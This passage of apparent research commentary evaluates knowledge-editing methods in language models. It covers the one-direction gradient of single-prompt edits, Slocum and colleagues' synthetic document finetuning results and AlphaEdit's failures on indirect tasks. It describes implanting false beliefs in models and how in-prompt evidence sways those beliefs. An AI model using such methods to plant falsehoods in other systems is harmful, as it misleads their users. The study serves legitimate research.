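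A fair test also shouldn't hold edited facts to a standard that ordinary knowledge doesn't meet. Training on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" gives the model a gradient for predicting "Paris" from the tower, but none for predicting the tower from a later mention of Paris. A model can answer questions in both directions about the real tower because its training data contains the fact in both directions. An edit from one prompt supplies only one direction, as would a true fact that appeared only once in the training data.

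Evidence in the prompt can also override real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a simulated web search result containing a detailed account of the truth, and belief in the inserted facts fell substantially. When they gave the unedited model a search result that supported the *false* account, it accepted the falsehood, for most kinds of fact, about as readily as the SDF models had accepted the truth. The loss of belief therefore came mostly from a general tendency to trust detailed evidence in the prompt. The same tendency could explain part of the superficial editing results, where the prompt contained the old answer.

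The same excuse doesn't apply to AlphaEdit's failures on indirect tasks, because those tasks don't show the model any contrary evidence. Prompting did well on the same tasks without changing any weights. If nobody will challenge the model and the fact fits in the prompt, a well-written prompt may be better than either an edit or SDF.
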